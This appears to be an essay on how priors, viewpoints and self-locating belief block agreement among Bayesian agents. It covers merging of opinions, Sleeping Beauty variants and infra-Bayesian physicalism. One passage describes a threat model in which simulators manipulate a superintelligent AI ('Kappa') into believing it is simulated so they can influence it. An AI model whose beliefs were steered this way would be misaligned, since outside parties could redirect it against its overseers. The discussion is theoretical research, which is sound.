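The agents exchange messages until their posteriors are compatible with some common prior. They then reason from that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure. The first stage accounts for the term in *D*, which can be very large because thirty yes-or-no facts make about a billion states. Nayebi also shows that for a broad class of protocols that first establish a common prior, the number of bits needed in some cases grows with *D* times the distance between the agents' priors.

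The upper bound probably doesn't hold as generally as stated. Nayebi's proof assumes that as long as the agents disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and split a cell of its partition. But suppose neither Ann nor Ben has any evidence about tomorrow's weather, and their priors for rain are 0.5 and 0.8. They can repeat these numbers forever without learning anything, since each would announce the same number whatever the weather turned out to be. No cell splits, and no single prior fits both of them. The theorem seems to need a further condition that excludes such cases, so it doesn't show that talking alone can overcome a difference in priors.

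### Watching the same data

Shared evidence can do what talking can't in that example. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem on merging of opinions. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same endless sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with priors *P* and *Q* over all the sequences they might see. Ben's prior is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Ann's if he gives positive probability only to events to which she also gives positive probability. Under a mild technical condition that always holds for coin tosses, the theorem then says that, with *Q*-probability 1,

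$$\sup_{D} \left| P(D \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(D \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \right| \to 0,$$

where *D* ranges over all events about the observations still to come. So their forecasts merge for the whole future, not just for the next toss. The guarantee is from Ben's point of view: he is certain that it will happen. If each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, both are certain.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben both think that a coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time. Ann gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, while Ben is 99% sure that the coin is biased. Their probabilities of heads on the first toss are about 0.58 and 0.67. If the first hundred tosses include fifty heads, that result is about 361 times as likely with a fair coin as with the biased one. Ann's probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.500, and Ben's is 0.536. If the second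 hundred tosses also include fifty heads, both probabilities round to 0.500.

Now suppose that Ann is certain the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and Ben is certain it is fair. Their forecasts stay at 2/3 and 1/2 whatever tosses they see. Both give every finite run of heads and tails positive probability, so neither can ever observe something they had ruled out. Their priors are incompatible only over infinite sequences. By the law of large numbers, Ben gives probability 1 to the sequences in which the long-run share of heads is exactly 1/2, and Ann gives those sequences probability 0.

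The condition is sufficient for merging in this strong sense, but forecasts for the next toss can converge without it. If Ann spread her prior evenly over all possible biases, she would still assign probability 0 to the event "exactly half heads in the long run", and she and Ben would disagree completely about it forever. But if the coin was fair, her forecast for the next toss would approach his 1/2.

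Two robots whose simplicity priors use different programming languages meet the condition as long as both priors give some weight to every hypothesis on the same list. Each prior is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other, however different the weights. But the theorem also requires the robots to watch the same sequence, which two Cartesian robots with separate cameras don't do.

### What merging leaves open

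Merging is agreement about what people will observe. Suppose a friend tosses a coin out of sight and reports the results. Ann and Ben each give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair and the friend reports every toss. Ann gives 0.4 to the coin having two heads, and 0.1 to it being fair while the friend reports only the heads. Ben gives these two hypotheses 0.1 and 0.4. After twenty reports of heads, both have practically ruled out a fair coin with every toss reported. Ann is now about 80% confident that the coin has two heads and Ben is about 80% confident that it's fair, but both are almost certain that the next report will be heads.

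More reports won't help, because

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x)}{P(H_2 \mid x)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_2)},$$

and when both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the last factor is 1. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at whatever the prior made it. The same applies to a universe and a perfect simulation of that universe. If two agents start with different odds on being simulated, they can watch the same data forever and keep exactly those odds. If they start with the same odds, they will keep those too, but the shared prior is then responsible for the agreement, not the merging theorem.

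Even for things that the data would eventually settle, the theorem doesn't limit how long merging will take. Mailath and Samuelson show in their appendices that when agents with different priors see the same growing body of evidence, Bayesian updating places almost no restriction on their beliefs over any finite period. An agent can get good news only if bad news was also possible, but apart from that, some prior will produce almost any pattern of beliefs. This gap is serious if simulators might supply accurate data until a chosen day, because two agents who give that hypothesis different weights can still disagree about that day when it arrives.

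### One world, different variables

People who share a prior and talk honestly may still disagree if they pay attention to different features of the world. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) describe a state as a long list of variables. Each agent has a *model*, which is the set of variables she considers relevant, and she ignores the rest. For instance, one investor looks at a firm's debts and sales, while another looks at its past share prices. For any values of the variables in her model, each agent knows how often the event in question occurs. All the agents' probabilities come from one underlying distribution, so they start with the same probability for the event.

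In one of their examples there are four variables, each 0 or 1, and the event is that at least two of them are 1. The first two variables match three-quarters of the time, and so do the last two, independently of the first two. Ann considers all four relevant and sees the second and third. Ben considers only the last two relevant and sees the fourth. Suppose the values are 0, 1, 1, 0. Ann has seen two 1s, so she announces that the event is certain. Ben starts at a probability of 7/16. He can infer from her announcement that the second and third variables are both 1, but he considers the second irrelevant and updates only on the third. He moves to 5/8 and stays there, because in his model the event occurs 5/8 of the time when the last two variables are 1 and 0.

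If the agents know each other's models, their final beliefs are common knowledge and can still differ. But one agent can't end up certain that the event occurred while another is certain that it didn't, since an agent in this set-up becomes certain only when she is right. And if the agents have the same finite model, they end with the same belief no matter how the information is divided among them.

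Averaging the agents' beliefs doesn't reliably produce the best-informed belief. In another example, two agents each see the one variable they consider relevant, and end with probabilities of 1/2 and 9/16. Someone who used both variables would assign 7/8. Mailath and Samuelson prove that in a broad class of cases where the agents' models don't overlap, there are states in which the best-informed belief lies outside the range of the agents' beliefs.

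Ben's refusal to learn from a colleague who is certain looks unreasonable, and the result depends on it. Mailath and Samuelson assume that agents never consider changing their models. They defend this by arguing that no finite body of data can identify the right model, because an agent can always blame an anomaly on a factor she hasn't observed. They also cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén, which found that 75 professional forecasters of US inflation appeared to update like Bayesians but with different models, and largely kept those models.

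Two agents with different models are very likely to end up with similar beliefs about an event if the probabilities their models give it are strongly enough correlated, whatever information each agent has. In the extreme case, the models share no variables, but their variables are perfectly correlated, so the agents have the same model expressed in different terms. Two agents with cameras pointed at the same room might come close to this for events in the room, but they would not for a question such as which camera is their own.

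## How an observer's viewpoint enters its beliefs

Two robots in a room could agree about where everything is, including their cameras, but each would still need to know which camera was its own. For a Cartesian agent with a simplicity prior, specifying which camera is its own takes some number of bits, and that number can affect what the agent believes about the rest of the world.

### What a bridge rule costs

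A Cartesian hypothesis consists of some physics and a bridge rule. If the physics $W$ takes $\ell(W)$ bits to write down and the bridge rule $b$ takes $\ell(b)$ bits, the hypothesis gets the weight

$$2^{-(\ell(W)+\ell(b))}.$$

Suppose Alice and Bob are robots with the same software, standing at opposite ends of a room. A lump of iron lies under the floor, where neither robot can detect it. In world $W_1$ the iron is under Alice, and in world $W_2$ it is under Bob. The worlds are otherwise alike, and the physics of each takes 100 bits. In $W_1$, the rule "the camera above the iron" picks out Alice's camera and takes 10 bits. In $W_2$ she needs "the camera at the other end of the room from the iron", which takes 14. Bob needs 14 bits in $W_1$ and 10 in $W_2$. Real bridge rules would be far longer, but only the difference matters. Alice's odds for $W_1$ over $W_2$ are

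$$\frac{2^{-(100+10)}}{2^{-(100+14)}} = 2^4 = 16.$$

So Alice holds odds of 16 to 1 that the iron is under her, and Bob holds the same odds that it is under him. Each favours the world in which its own camera is easier to describe, even though neither has any evidence about the iron.

Sharing evidence doesn't make the robots agree, because everything they have seen is equally likely in both worlds. Announcing their odds doesn't help either if they have read each other's code, since each can already work out what the other will say. If the code and all the data are common knowledge, then so are their posteriors for $W_1$, 16/17 and 1/17, and these still differ. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because the robots lack a common prior. No single probability measure over the two worlds gives both numbers on the same evidence.

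Even a few bits may matter for a long time, because once an agent has discarded the bad predictors, data that distinguish between the remaining good ones may come slowly. In the iron example, such data come only if somebody digs. Kosoy and Appel made the general point in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in reply to the objection that even a long bridge rule shouldn't hold an agent back for long, since an agent with the Solomonoff prior needs only about a kilobyte's worth of wrong predictions to learn to predict as well as any thousand-bit hypothesis.

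### One prior over worlds and places

An obvious objection is that Alice and Bob do have a common prior. Identical software gives identical weights to every pair of a world and a place in it, and the robots differ only in which place they occupy. The total lengths in bits are:

| | $W_1$ | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Camera at Alice's end | 110 | 114 |
| Camera at Bob's end | 114 | 110 |

This is correct but incomplete. The two worlds have the same total weight, so a robot that didn't yet know which end its camera was at would give even odds on the iron. Alice then learns that her camera is at Alice's end, conditions on the top row and gets 16 to 1. Bob conditions on the bottom row, and neither of them breaks a rule of probability.

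But besides a shared measure on a shared set of states, Aumann's theorem requires the same state to be the actual one for both agents. If the iron is under Alice, her actual pair is $W_1$ with Alice's end, while Bob's is $W_1$ with Bob's end. Her cell is the top row and his is the bottom row, and the rows have no pair in common. Aumann's proof requires each agent's cells to add up to the same set $M$. Here they don't, so the posteriors need not be equal. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors doesn't help, since the two robots' priors have the same origin.

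We could try to restore a single actual state by listing the world and the robots' places, and counting the bits in their bridge rules, but then the robots' beliefs about the iron would depend on which robots we list. If we list the original two, each world takes 100 + 10 + 14 = 124 bits, and both robots are back at even odds. If we add a third robot, Carol, whose bridge rule takes 10 bits in $W_1$ and 13 in $W_2$, everyone moves to 8 to 1 in favour of $W_1$. It seems better to compare worlds by their physics alone, which is roughly how physicalist hypotheses work.

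The shared prior over places is odd in any case. Kosoy and Appel pointed out that it takes about as many bits to link a stream of observations to a clump of dust in outer space as to a computer. Before it observes anything, a Cartesian agent should therefore find it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the computer.

### The Holy One and the milkmaid

A simulator could deliberately create the kind of advantage that the iron gave one robot by accident. Kosoy and Appel described a superintelligent Cartesian AI called Kappa and an agent called Mu, who lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in such a way that a very short bridge rule leads to Kappa's observations. Kappa may then become overwhelmingly confident that it is in one of these simulations.

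In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy explained why two people in the same world might react differently to such a hypothesis. She wrote that the simulation hypothesis seems convincing if you are the Holy One, presumably because simulators would want to influence somebody important. It seems less convincing if you are a milkmaid: "why would the attackers target a milkmaid?" If the milkmaid did find a simulation hypothesis convincing, it might be a different one, with different simulators who have different aims.

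Some invented numbers show how far apart the two could be. Suppose that describing the simulators' universe takes 20 bits more than describing ordinary physics, and that in the ordinary world each person's bridge rule takes 100 bits. The simulators write the Holy One's experiences to a clearly labelled output, which cuts that bridge rule to 60 bits. The simulation hypothesis is then 20 bits shorter overall for the Holy One, who favours it by $2^{20}$, about a million to one. The simulators have no reason to label the milkmaid's experiences, so her bridge rule still takes 100 bits. For her the simulation hypothesis is 20 bits longer overall, and she favours ordinary physics by about a million to one.

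Another participant in the discussion found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument of this kind. Kosoy asked him to imagine that only the simulation hypothesis explained the precise values of certain physical constants. That would be strong evidence, but the milkmaid could have it too. It would multiply her odds and the Holy One's by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at $2^{40}$. Enough evidence of this sort would convince them both for practical purposes, but with any less they would still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true.

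### The choice of programming language

As well as on the agent's viewpoint, a simplicity prior depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *universal machine*, the idealised computer that runs hypotheses as programs. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if an interpreter comes first. If an interpreter for machine $V$ takes $c$ bits on machine $U$, then for every world

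$$\ell_U(W) \le \ell_V(W) + c,$$

where $\ell_U(W)$ is the length of the shortest program for $W$ on machine $U$. If interpreters in both directions take at most $c$ bits, then the odds that the two machines give for any pair of worlds differ by a factor of at most $2^{2c}$.

The disagreement has a limit, and data will overcome it wherever the worlds make different predictions. Where they make the same predictions, data can't reduce the disagreement, and the limit allows it to be very large. With $c = 100$, the factor can be as large as $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. Even ordinary differences between languages matter. If one language has a built-in command that shortens $W_1$ by 4 bits and another lacks it, that alone produces a factor of 16.

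Removing bridge rules doesn't remove this problem, because a physicalist agent also has to write its hypotheses in some language. A viewpoint can even be hidden in the language. If a language had a one-bit command for finding Alice's camera in $W_1$, an agent using that language would favour Alice's position without any explicit reason to.

### Sleeping Beauty

Neither robot's odds look sensible, and a better way of reasoning about places might remove the disagreement. Philosophers have studied such reasoning as *self-locating belief*, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Much of their debate concerns the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000.

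Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can't tell which day it is and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

*Halfers* answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew that she would wake up. *Thirders* answer 1/3. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2024) goes through Elga's argument for 1/3. There are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails possibilities are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, since the experimenters could put off the toss until Monday evening. So each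 of the three possibilities has probability 1/3.

A halfer who accepts the point about tails has to give heads a probability of 1/2 and each of the two tails possibilities 1/4. If someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday, ordinary conditioning raises her credence in heads to 2/3, even if the experimenters haven't tossed the coin yet. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this. Double halfers keep her credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Barlow shows that most of them have to change the definition of conditional probability to do so.

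### Four people and one Waker

A single Beauty has nobody to disagree with, but John Pittard's *When Beauties Disagree* (2015) describes a one-night experiment with four participants, A, B, C and D. The experimenters choose one of them at random to be the Waker and put all four to sleep. Three times during the night, they wake the Waker and one of the others, a different one each time. They let the pair talk for about 15 minutes, then send them back to sleep with a drug that erases the memory. So the Waker wakes three times and everybody else wakes once.

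A wakes up and sees B. One of them must be the Waker, and the question is how likely it is to be A.

Pittard is a halfer, and Barlow's calculation gives the numbers that such a halfer reaches. Before going to sleep, A has a 1/4 chance of being the Waker. If she is, then her present waking is equally likely to be any of three, so the chance that her partner is B is 1/3. If B is the Waker, which also has a probability of 1/4, A's partner is certain to be B. If the Waker is C or D, she can't be with B at all. Therefore

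$$P(\text{A is the Waker} \mid \text{A is with B}) = \frac{\frac14 \cdot \frac13}{\frac14 \cdot \frac13 + \frac14 \cdot 1} = \frac14.$$

A gives B a probability of 3/4 of being the Waker. B reasons the same way and gives A a probability of 3/4. Even if they spend their 15 minutes telling each other everything they know, neither will change their probability.

Thirders don't have this problem. A and B wake together exactly once whether A or B is the Waker, so both assign probability 1/2 to each possibility. An experimenter who knew only that A and B had woken together at some point would assign the same probabilities.

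So would Aumann. If a state specifies only who the Waker is, there are four equally likely states, and both women know that the Waker is A or B, so conditioning gives 1/2. The halfer gets 1/4 by treating "this waking" as a random draw from one's own wakings. A and B draw from different sets of wakings, so they condition on different events, much as Alice and Bob conditioned on different rows.

### What halfers can say

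Pittard accepts the disagreement. According to Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), Pittard thinks the situation may be "robustly perspectival", meaning that two people in it ought to hold different beliefs even though they have the same evidence and can communicate freely. In the forum post *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a double halfer also claims to explain the disagreement by perspective.

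Conitzer replies that a bookmaker could easily profit from such a pair. The bookmaker could sell A a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if B is the Waker, and sell B a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if A is. Each thinks her ticket is worth 75 cents. The bookmaker collects $1.40 and pays out $1.

That seems too quick, because it treats each bet as the only one. Suppose the bookmaker makes these offers to every pair, and A decides the evening before whether to accept. If she is the Waker, which has probability 1/4, she buys three losing tickets and loses $2.10. Otherwise she buys one winning ticket and gains 30 cents. On average she loses 30 cents, so she should refuse. She should pay at most 50 cents a ticket, as a thirder would. Two halfers who planned their bets this way would bet as if they agreed, even though they would tell each other that they disagreed. Barlow points out more generally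 that bets don't settle the Sleeping Beauty problem, because we first have to decide how Beauty should count the gains and losses of her other wakings.

Other halfers avoid the disagreement by following the *Halfer Rule*, under which an observer crosses out the worlds that her evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, regardless of how many wakings each world contains. When A sees B, she crosses out the worlds in which C or D is the Waker and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other two.

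Conitzer's main example challenges this rule. The experimenters toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, showing her coin one on Monday and coin two on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart and doesn't remember Monday. If she sees heads, under the rule she eliminates only the world with two tails. That leaves three worlds with probability 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them. If she sees tails, she also gives a match 1/3. So on Sunday she gives a match 1/2, even though she knows she will give it 1/3 whatever she sees. If she is told the day after seeing a coin, she returns to 1/2, whichever day it is. This conflicts with what *Too clever by halving* calls the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle: if you would give something the same probability whether or not some condition held, you should give it that probability now.

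Conitzer finds a version of halfing that gets the two-coin example right. In this version, Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from her wakings in the actual world. But the same reasoning led A and B to 1/4 and 3/4, so this version brings back Pittard's disagreement.

Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, argues that both answers are correct because they concern different events in different set-ups. Roughly, 1/2 is the share of tosses that land heads, and 1/3 is the share of wakings that follow heads. This works well for the original problem but is harder to apply to A and B, who are both asking who the Waker is.

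*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang 2026) defends the halfer position for both the classical problem and its quantum version. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) argues against that position using only principles that Lewis's followers accept. It argues that if Beauty dreams, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 in the dream and has to lower it once she learns that she has been woken today.

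### Why agreement favours thirders

The thirder's answer matches what someone else would believe on meeting Beauty. In *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024), a prince meets her during the experiment. Suppose he visits on Monday or Tuesday at random. He would find her awake half the time after heads and always after tails, so finding her awake lowers his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 by ordinary conditioning. A thirder Beauty agrees with him. A halfer of Lewis's kind does not, because she thinks the prince is equally likely to visit at any waking and meeting him therefore leaves her credence at 1/2.

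Barlow turns this into a theorem. He imagines an outside observer who telephones a numbered room and finds somebody there. The person in the room now knows its number, and the two can pool everything they know. Barlow's *principle of equivalent information* requires them to give the same probability to any event in the world. He adds a principle of indifference, by which someone who knows only which rooms are occupied considers herself equally likely to be in any of them. Under a mild condition, only the thirder's way of assigning probabilities satisfies both principles. The halfer also wants to keep the outside observer's original probabilities for the world. Barlow shows that this is impossible unless, leaving aside cases where nobody is in the rooms, the number of people in them is fixed in advance.

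So demanding agreement can lead to the thirder's answer, but that answer brings a strange preference for universes with more observers. Suppose two cosmological theories start out equally likely, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A thirder who extends her reasoning to this case will favour the theory with more observers by a trillion to one before making any observation. Nick Bostrom called this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem and rejected thirding because of it. Barlow considers the halfer's difficulties more immediate. He also finds that in systems with many observers and many independent parts, halfers and thirders draw nearly the same conclusions from what they observe.

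Halfers and thirders would both give even odds about the iron, unlike Alice and Bob. The room contains two robots in both worlds, so the number of observers is the same. Alice and Bob disagree only because their prior gives more weight to places that are easier to describe.

### A no-go theorem for copied observers

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a quantum system inside a closed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result, but under quantum theory, Wigner, who is outside, seemingly should describe the friend as in a superposition of having seen different results. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that the central puzzle isn't specific to quantum theory, and that similar conflicts arise in classical physics once someone can copy observers. Their paper, published in *Quantum*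 in 2026, includes a "classical no-go theorem", a proof that three plausible assumptions can't all hold.

A machine makes *N* copies of Freya and *N* of Wigner, and puts one of each in each of *N* identical laboratories. Someone tosses a fair coin in every laboratory. If it lands heads, the machine copies that laboratory's Freya again, so that there are *M* of her, but it never makes another Wigner. Then everyone wakes up, unable to tell whether there are extra Freyas, and says how likely it is that their own laboratory's coin landed tails. The assumptions are:

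- Elga's principle of indifference: someone who knows that she is one of several copies, and can't tell which, should consider herself equally likely to be any of them.
- No update on irrelevant information: if all the copies will go through the same procedure independently, learning which copy she is doesn't change her predictions.
- Probabilistic consistency: if she is certain that someone else, using the same theory and with the same knowledge of the world, is pretty sure of something, then she can be pretty sure of it too.

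With a large number of laboratories, about half the coins land heads. There are *M* Freyas for each coin that lands heads and one for each that lands tails, so by indifference Freya gives tails a probability of 1/(*M* + 1), or 1% if *M* is 99. Wigner gives tails a probability of 1/2.

Suppose that before the tosses Freya learns that she is in laboratory 7. By the second assumption, her prediction stays at 1%. But the other laboratories no longer matter to her, so her situation is the same as if there were only one. The result therefore also holds when *N* = 1, where a single coin lands the same way for both of them. Freya is 99% sure of heads, and Wigner knows this but still says 50%, which violates consistency.

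Jones and Müller use a bet to show that Freya isn't merely confused. Suppose *M* is 2 and everyone can buy a ticket for 66 cents that pays a dollar on heads. With a thousand laboratories, roughly a thousand Freyas gain 34 cents each and 500 lose 66 cents each, so together they gain about $10. Among the Wigners, 500 win and 500 lose, for a total loss of about $160.

Halfers and thirders give up different assumptions. A halfer says 1/2 when there is one laboratory and moves towards 1/3 as the number of laboratories grows (with two laboratories and *M* = 2, she says 5/12). If she learns her laboratory's number before the tosses, she goes back to 1/2, so she has to reject the second assumption. A thirder always says 1/3 and has to reject either consistency or the claim that Freya and Wigner have the same knowledge.

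The denial is fairly plausible. Suppose that Wigner talks to exactly one Freya, picked at random if there are several. If the coin lands tails, there is only one Freya, so he will talk to her. If it lands heads, each of the 99 Freyas has a 1/99 chance of talking to him. A thirder who is talking to Wigner therefore gives heads and tails equal probability, as he does. They disagree only while they are apart. In Pittard's experiment, by contrast, the halfers still disagree when they are in the same room and have told each other everything they can.

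So the theorem shows that knowing the same things about the world isn't enough to make observers who can be copied agree, unless they give up indifference or the second assumption. It doesn't rule out agreement once they pool everything they know. Jones and Müller estimate that running about ten copies of a simulated mind would slow a classical computer by not much more than a factor of a hundred, so experiments with copied minds should become possible well before their quantum counterparts.

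### Questions that only one observer can check

In another of Jones and Müller's experiments, a machine copies Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. The machine then erases both copies' memories and merges the copies into one person. Before it starts, Freya might reasonably wonder which colour she will see. Classical physics describes both rooms and both copies completely, but gives her no probability of seeing blue, and no outside observer could check such a probability by repeating the experiment.

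Jones and Müller call this kind of gap *Restriction A*: for some experiments, a theory provides no joint probability distribution for the observations of all the agents involved. It is harmless for agents to have different beliefs just because they have seen different things, but under Restriction A, no single probability space contains all their observations as events. Aumann's theorem starts from such a space, so it can't be used where the restriction applies until someone adds a rule for self-locating belief. The two candidate rules from halfers and thirders give different answers.

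Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, concludes that physics doesn't always determine what agents should believe. In his example, a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him asks his doctor whether he will wake up in the computer. The doctor, a convinced physicalist, replies that this isn't a real question, because there is a human being now and will be a simulation later, and the patient knows all the facts. Asking the simulated person won't settle the matter, since he will say yes in any case.

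Some questions about one's place can be replaced with questions that have an answer in the world. Müller, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Emily Adlam, calls these only superficially self-locating. "Where am I?" is one of them if the patient can instead ask "Where is the patient with this ID number?" Alice could likewise look up her serial number and find her camera on a plan of the room. The patient's earlier question has no such replacement, and Müller thinks no purely self-locating question does.

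Müller complains that the doctor leaves the patient with no guidance on something that matters a great deal to him. But the doctor's attitude helps with agreement, because two agents who refuse to assign probabilities to purely self-locating questions can't disagree about them, and have no private answers that could distort their beliefs about the world. An agent that has to act still can't ignore its place altogether, because it needs to know what its choices will affect.

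## Physicalist hypotheses and the computations a universe runs

A physicalist agent works out what its choices will affect by looking for the places where the universe runs the agent's program, rather than by first asking which camera is its own. Kosoy and Appel therefore had to define what it means for a universe to run a program. Their definition in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* treats every program alike and doesn't mention an agent, which is the main reason to hope that different agents who use it would reach the same beliefs.

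### Programs, states and hypotheses

The theory starts with a finite list of programs whose possible outputs come from a fixed, finite alphabet. A *computational universe* is an assignment of an output to every program on the list, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. For two programs that each return 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ is {00, 01, 10, 11}. Only one of the four is correct, but an agent that hasn't worked out what the programs return can't tell which. Some programs run forever and never return an output, but every element of $\Gamma$ still assigns them one. On AXRP, Filan's podcast, Kosoy explained that this does no harm because an agent will never see evidence about the invented output and so stays uncertain about it.

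The theory represents the physical world with a set $\Phi$ of states, each of which is a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis might describe the world in terms of people and tennis balls, and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, so it can link what a program returns to what happens in the world. For example, if a computer in the room runs a program and displays the result, $\Theta$ excludes the case where the program returns 1 and the screen shows 0. Nobody has to specify these links in advance, because the agent's prior covers hypotheses with all sorts of links and with none, and experience favours some of these hypotheses over others.

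The belief is a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, in this case on $\Gamma \times \Phi$. Because the set is convex, it contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy and Appel's sets are slightly more general, because they also contain every measure obtained by lowering some of a member's probabilities, so some members add up to less than one. An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its highest expected loss across the members of the set. If losses are never negative, the lowered measures can't increase this maximum.

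### Why one distribution isn't enough

To ask whether the world would look different if a program returned something else, an agent needs a hypothesis that covers both results. If the hypothesis is a single distribution under which the program certainly returns 0, it doesn't describe any world where the program returns 1. Kosoy and Appel's definition then counts the program as running, even if it has no connection to anything physical. Kosoy told a reader that the universe would always count as running 2 + 2.

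The agent needs *Knightian uncertainty* about each result, meaning that different members of its set give the result different probabilities, here covering every value from 0 to 1. Giving each result a probability of exactly 1/2 hardly helps, because that is still a definite claim about the program.

The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future actions. If a single distribution made the agent certain to raise its left hand, raising the right one would have probability zero. Its expected loss would then also be zero, so it would look like a perfect choice. Kosoy wasn't surprised that the theory needs sets, since an agent that is part of the universe can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

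### The bridge transform

The bridge transform extends a hypothesis with beliefs about which computational facts each physical state fixes. It records these facts as the subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$ containing the computational universes that the state leaves open. A small $\alpha$ means the state fixes a lot, and $\alpha = \Gamma$ means it fixes nothing. Kosoy and Appel call the fixed facts *physically manifest*.

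In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren illustrates this with the computation 7 × 9. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the answer 63, the universe runs that computation. If one member gives 16 and another 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or laid out 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

A physical state can also make a fact about two programs manifest without fixing either program's output. For example, it might fix only whether the outputs match, so that $\alpha$ is {00, 11} or {01, 10}.

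To decide which sets $\alpha$ are acceptable, the transform uses a replacement test. If the physical state really leaves open every member of $\alpha$, then replacing the correct computational universe with another member of $\alpha$ should give something that the hypothesis already allows. Let $\theta$ be a measure on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a physical state. Then $\theta$ belongs to the transformed belief $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if $y$ is in $\alpha$ for every triple with positive weight and, for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

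$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\big(\chi\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\big) \in \Theta.$$

From the inside out, the formula first applies $(s \times \mathrm{id})_*$, which replaces $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. Then $\chi$ deletes any triple in which $s(y)$ lies outside $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$. The resulting measure on $\Gamma \times \Phi$ must belong to $\Theta$.

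This causes a problem when a hypothesis is certain that the program outputs 0. The set $\alpha$ can't be {0, 1}, because replacing 0 with 1 produces a combination that the hypothesis excludes. So $\alpha$ has to be {0}, and the program counts as running.

### One program and two states

Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the world has two possible states, *a* and *b*. The agent has no idea what the program returns, but it assigns a definite probability to each state given each output.

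| Program returns | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The bottom row is the overlap between the two distributions, and it adds up to 0.5. This is the *upper probability* that the universe doesn't run the program, meaning the highest probability that any member of the transformed belief gives to this. Kosoy and Appel write it as

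$$1 - d_{TV} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8 - 0.3| + |0.2 - 0.7|\big) = 0.5,$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The universe could produce the numbers in the table by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the state is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4, whatever the program returns. If it lands tails, the state is *a* when the program returns 0 and *b* when it returns 1. The program therefore needs to run only if the coin lands tails.

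The argument in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows where 0.5 comes from. When the program returns 0, we can give $\alpha$ = {0, 1} to the overlap, which is 0.3 of the weight on *a* and all 0.2 on *b*, and $\alpha$ = {0} to the other 0.5 on *a*. If we then replace 0 with 1, the weight with $\alpha$ = {0} disappears, because 1 isn't in {0}. This leaves 0.3 on *a* and 0.2 on *b* with the program returning 1, which is within the 0.3 and 0.7 that the hypothesis allows. The remaining weight totals only 0.5, so the test needs the measures that add up to less than one. Giving {0, 1} to any more weight would fail the test, because extra weight on *a* would exceed the limit for output 1 and extra weight on *b* would exceed the limit for output 0.

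If the two rows had been identical, the upper probability would have been 1. If they hadn't overlapped, it would have been 0, and the agent could have been sure the program was running. The same calculation applies to Kosoy's red room, with the agent's own program in place of this one.

### One domain for every agent

Once the agent has transformed a hypothesis, it drops the physical states. What remains is a belief about pairs $(y, \alpha)$, in other words about what programs return and which facts about them are manifest. The set of these pairs is called $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$. The agent does this for each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ and then averages the results, using the prior weights $\zeta(i)$:

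$$\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) = \sum_i \zeta(i)\, \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\, \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i).$$

Suppose Alice and Bob, the robots in the room, have the same prior over physicalist hypotheses. The formula doesn't depend on a robot's code, camera or goals. So before they observe anything, they have identical beliefs about computations, even if their software has nothing else in common. Cartesian robots couldn't share beliefs this way.

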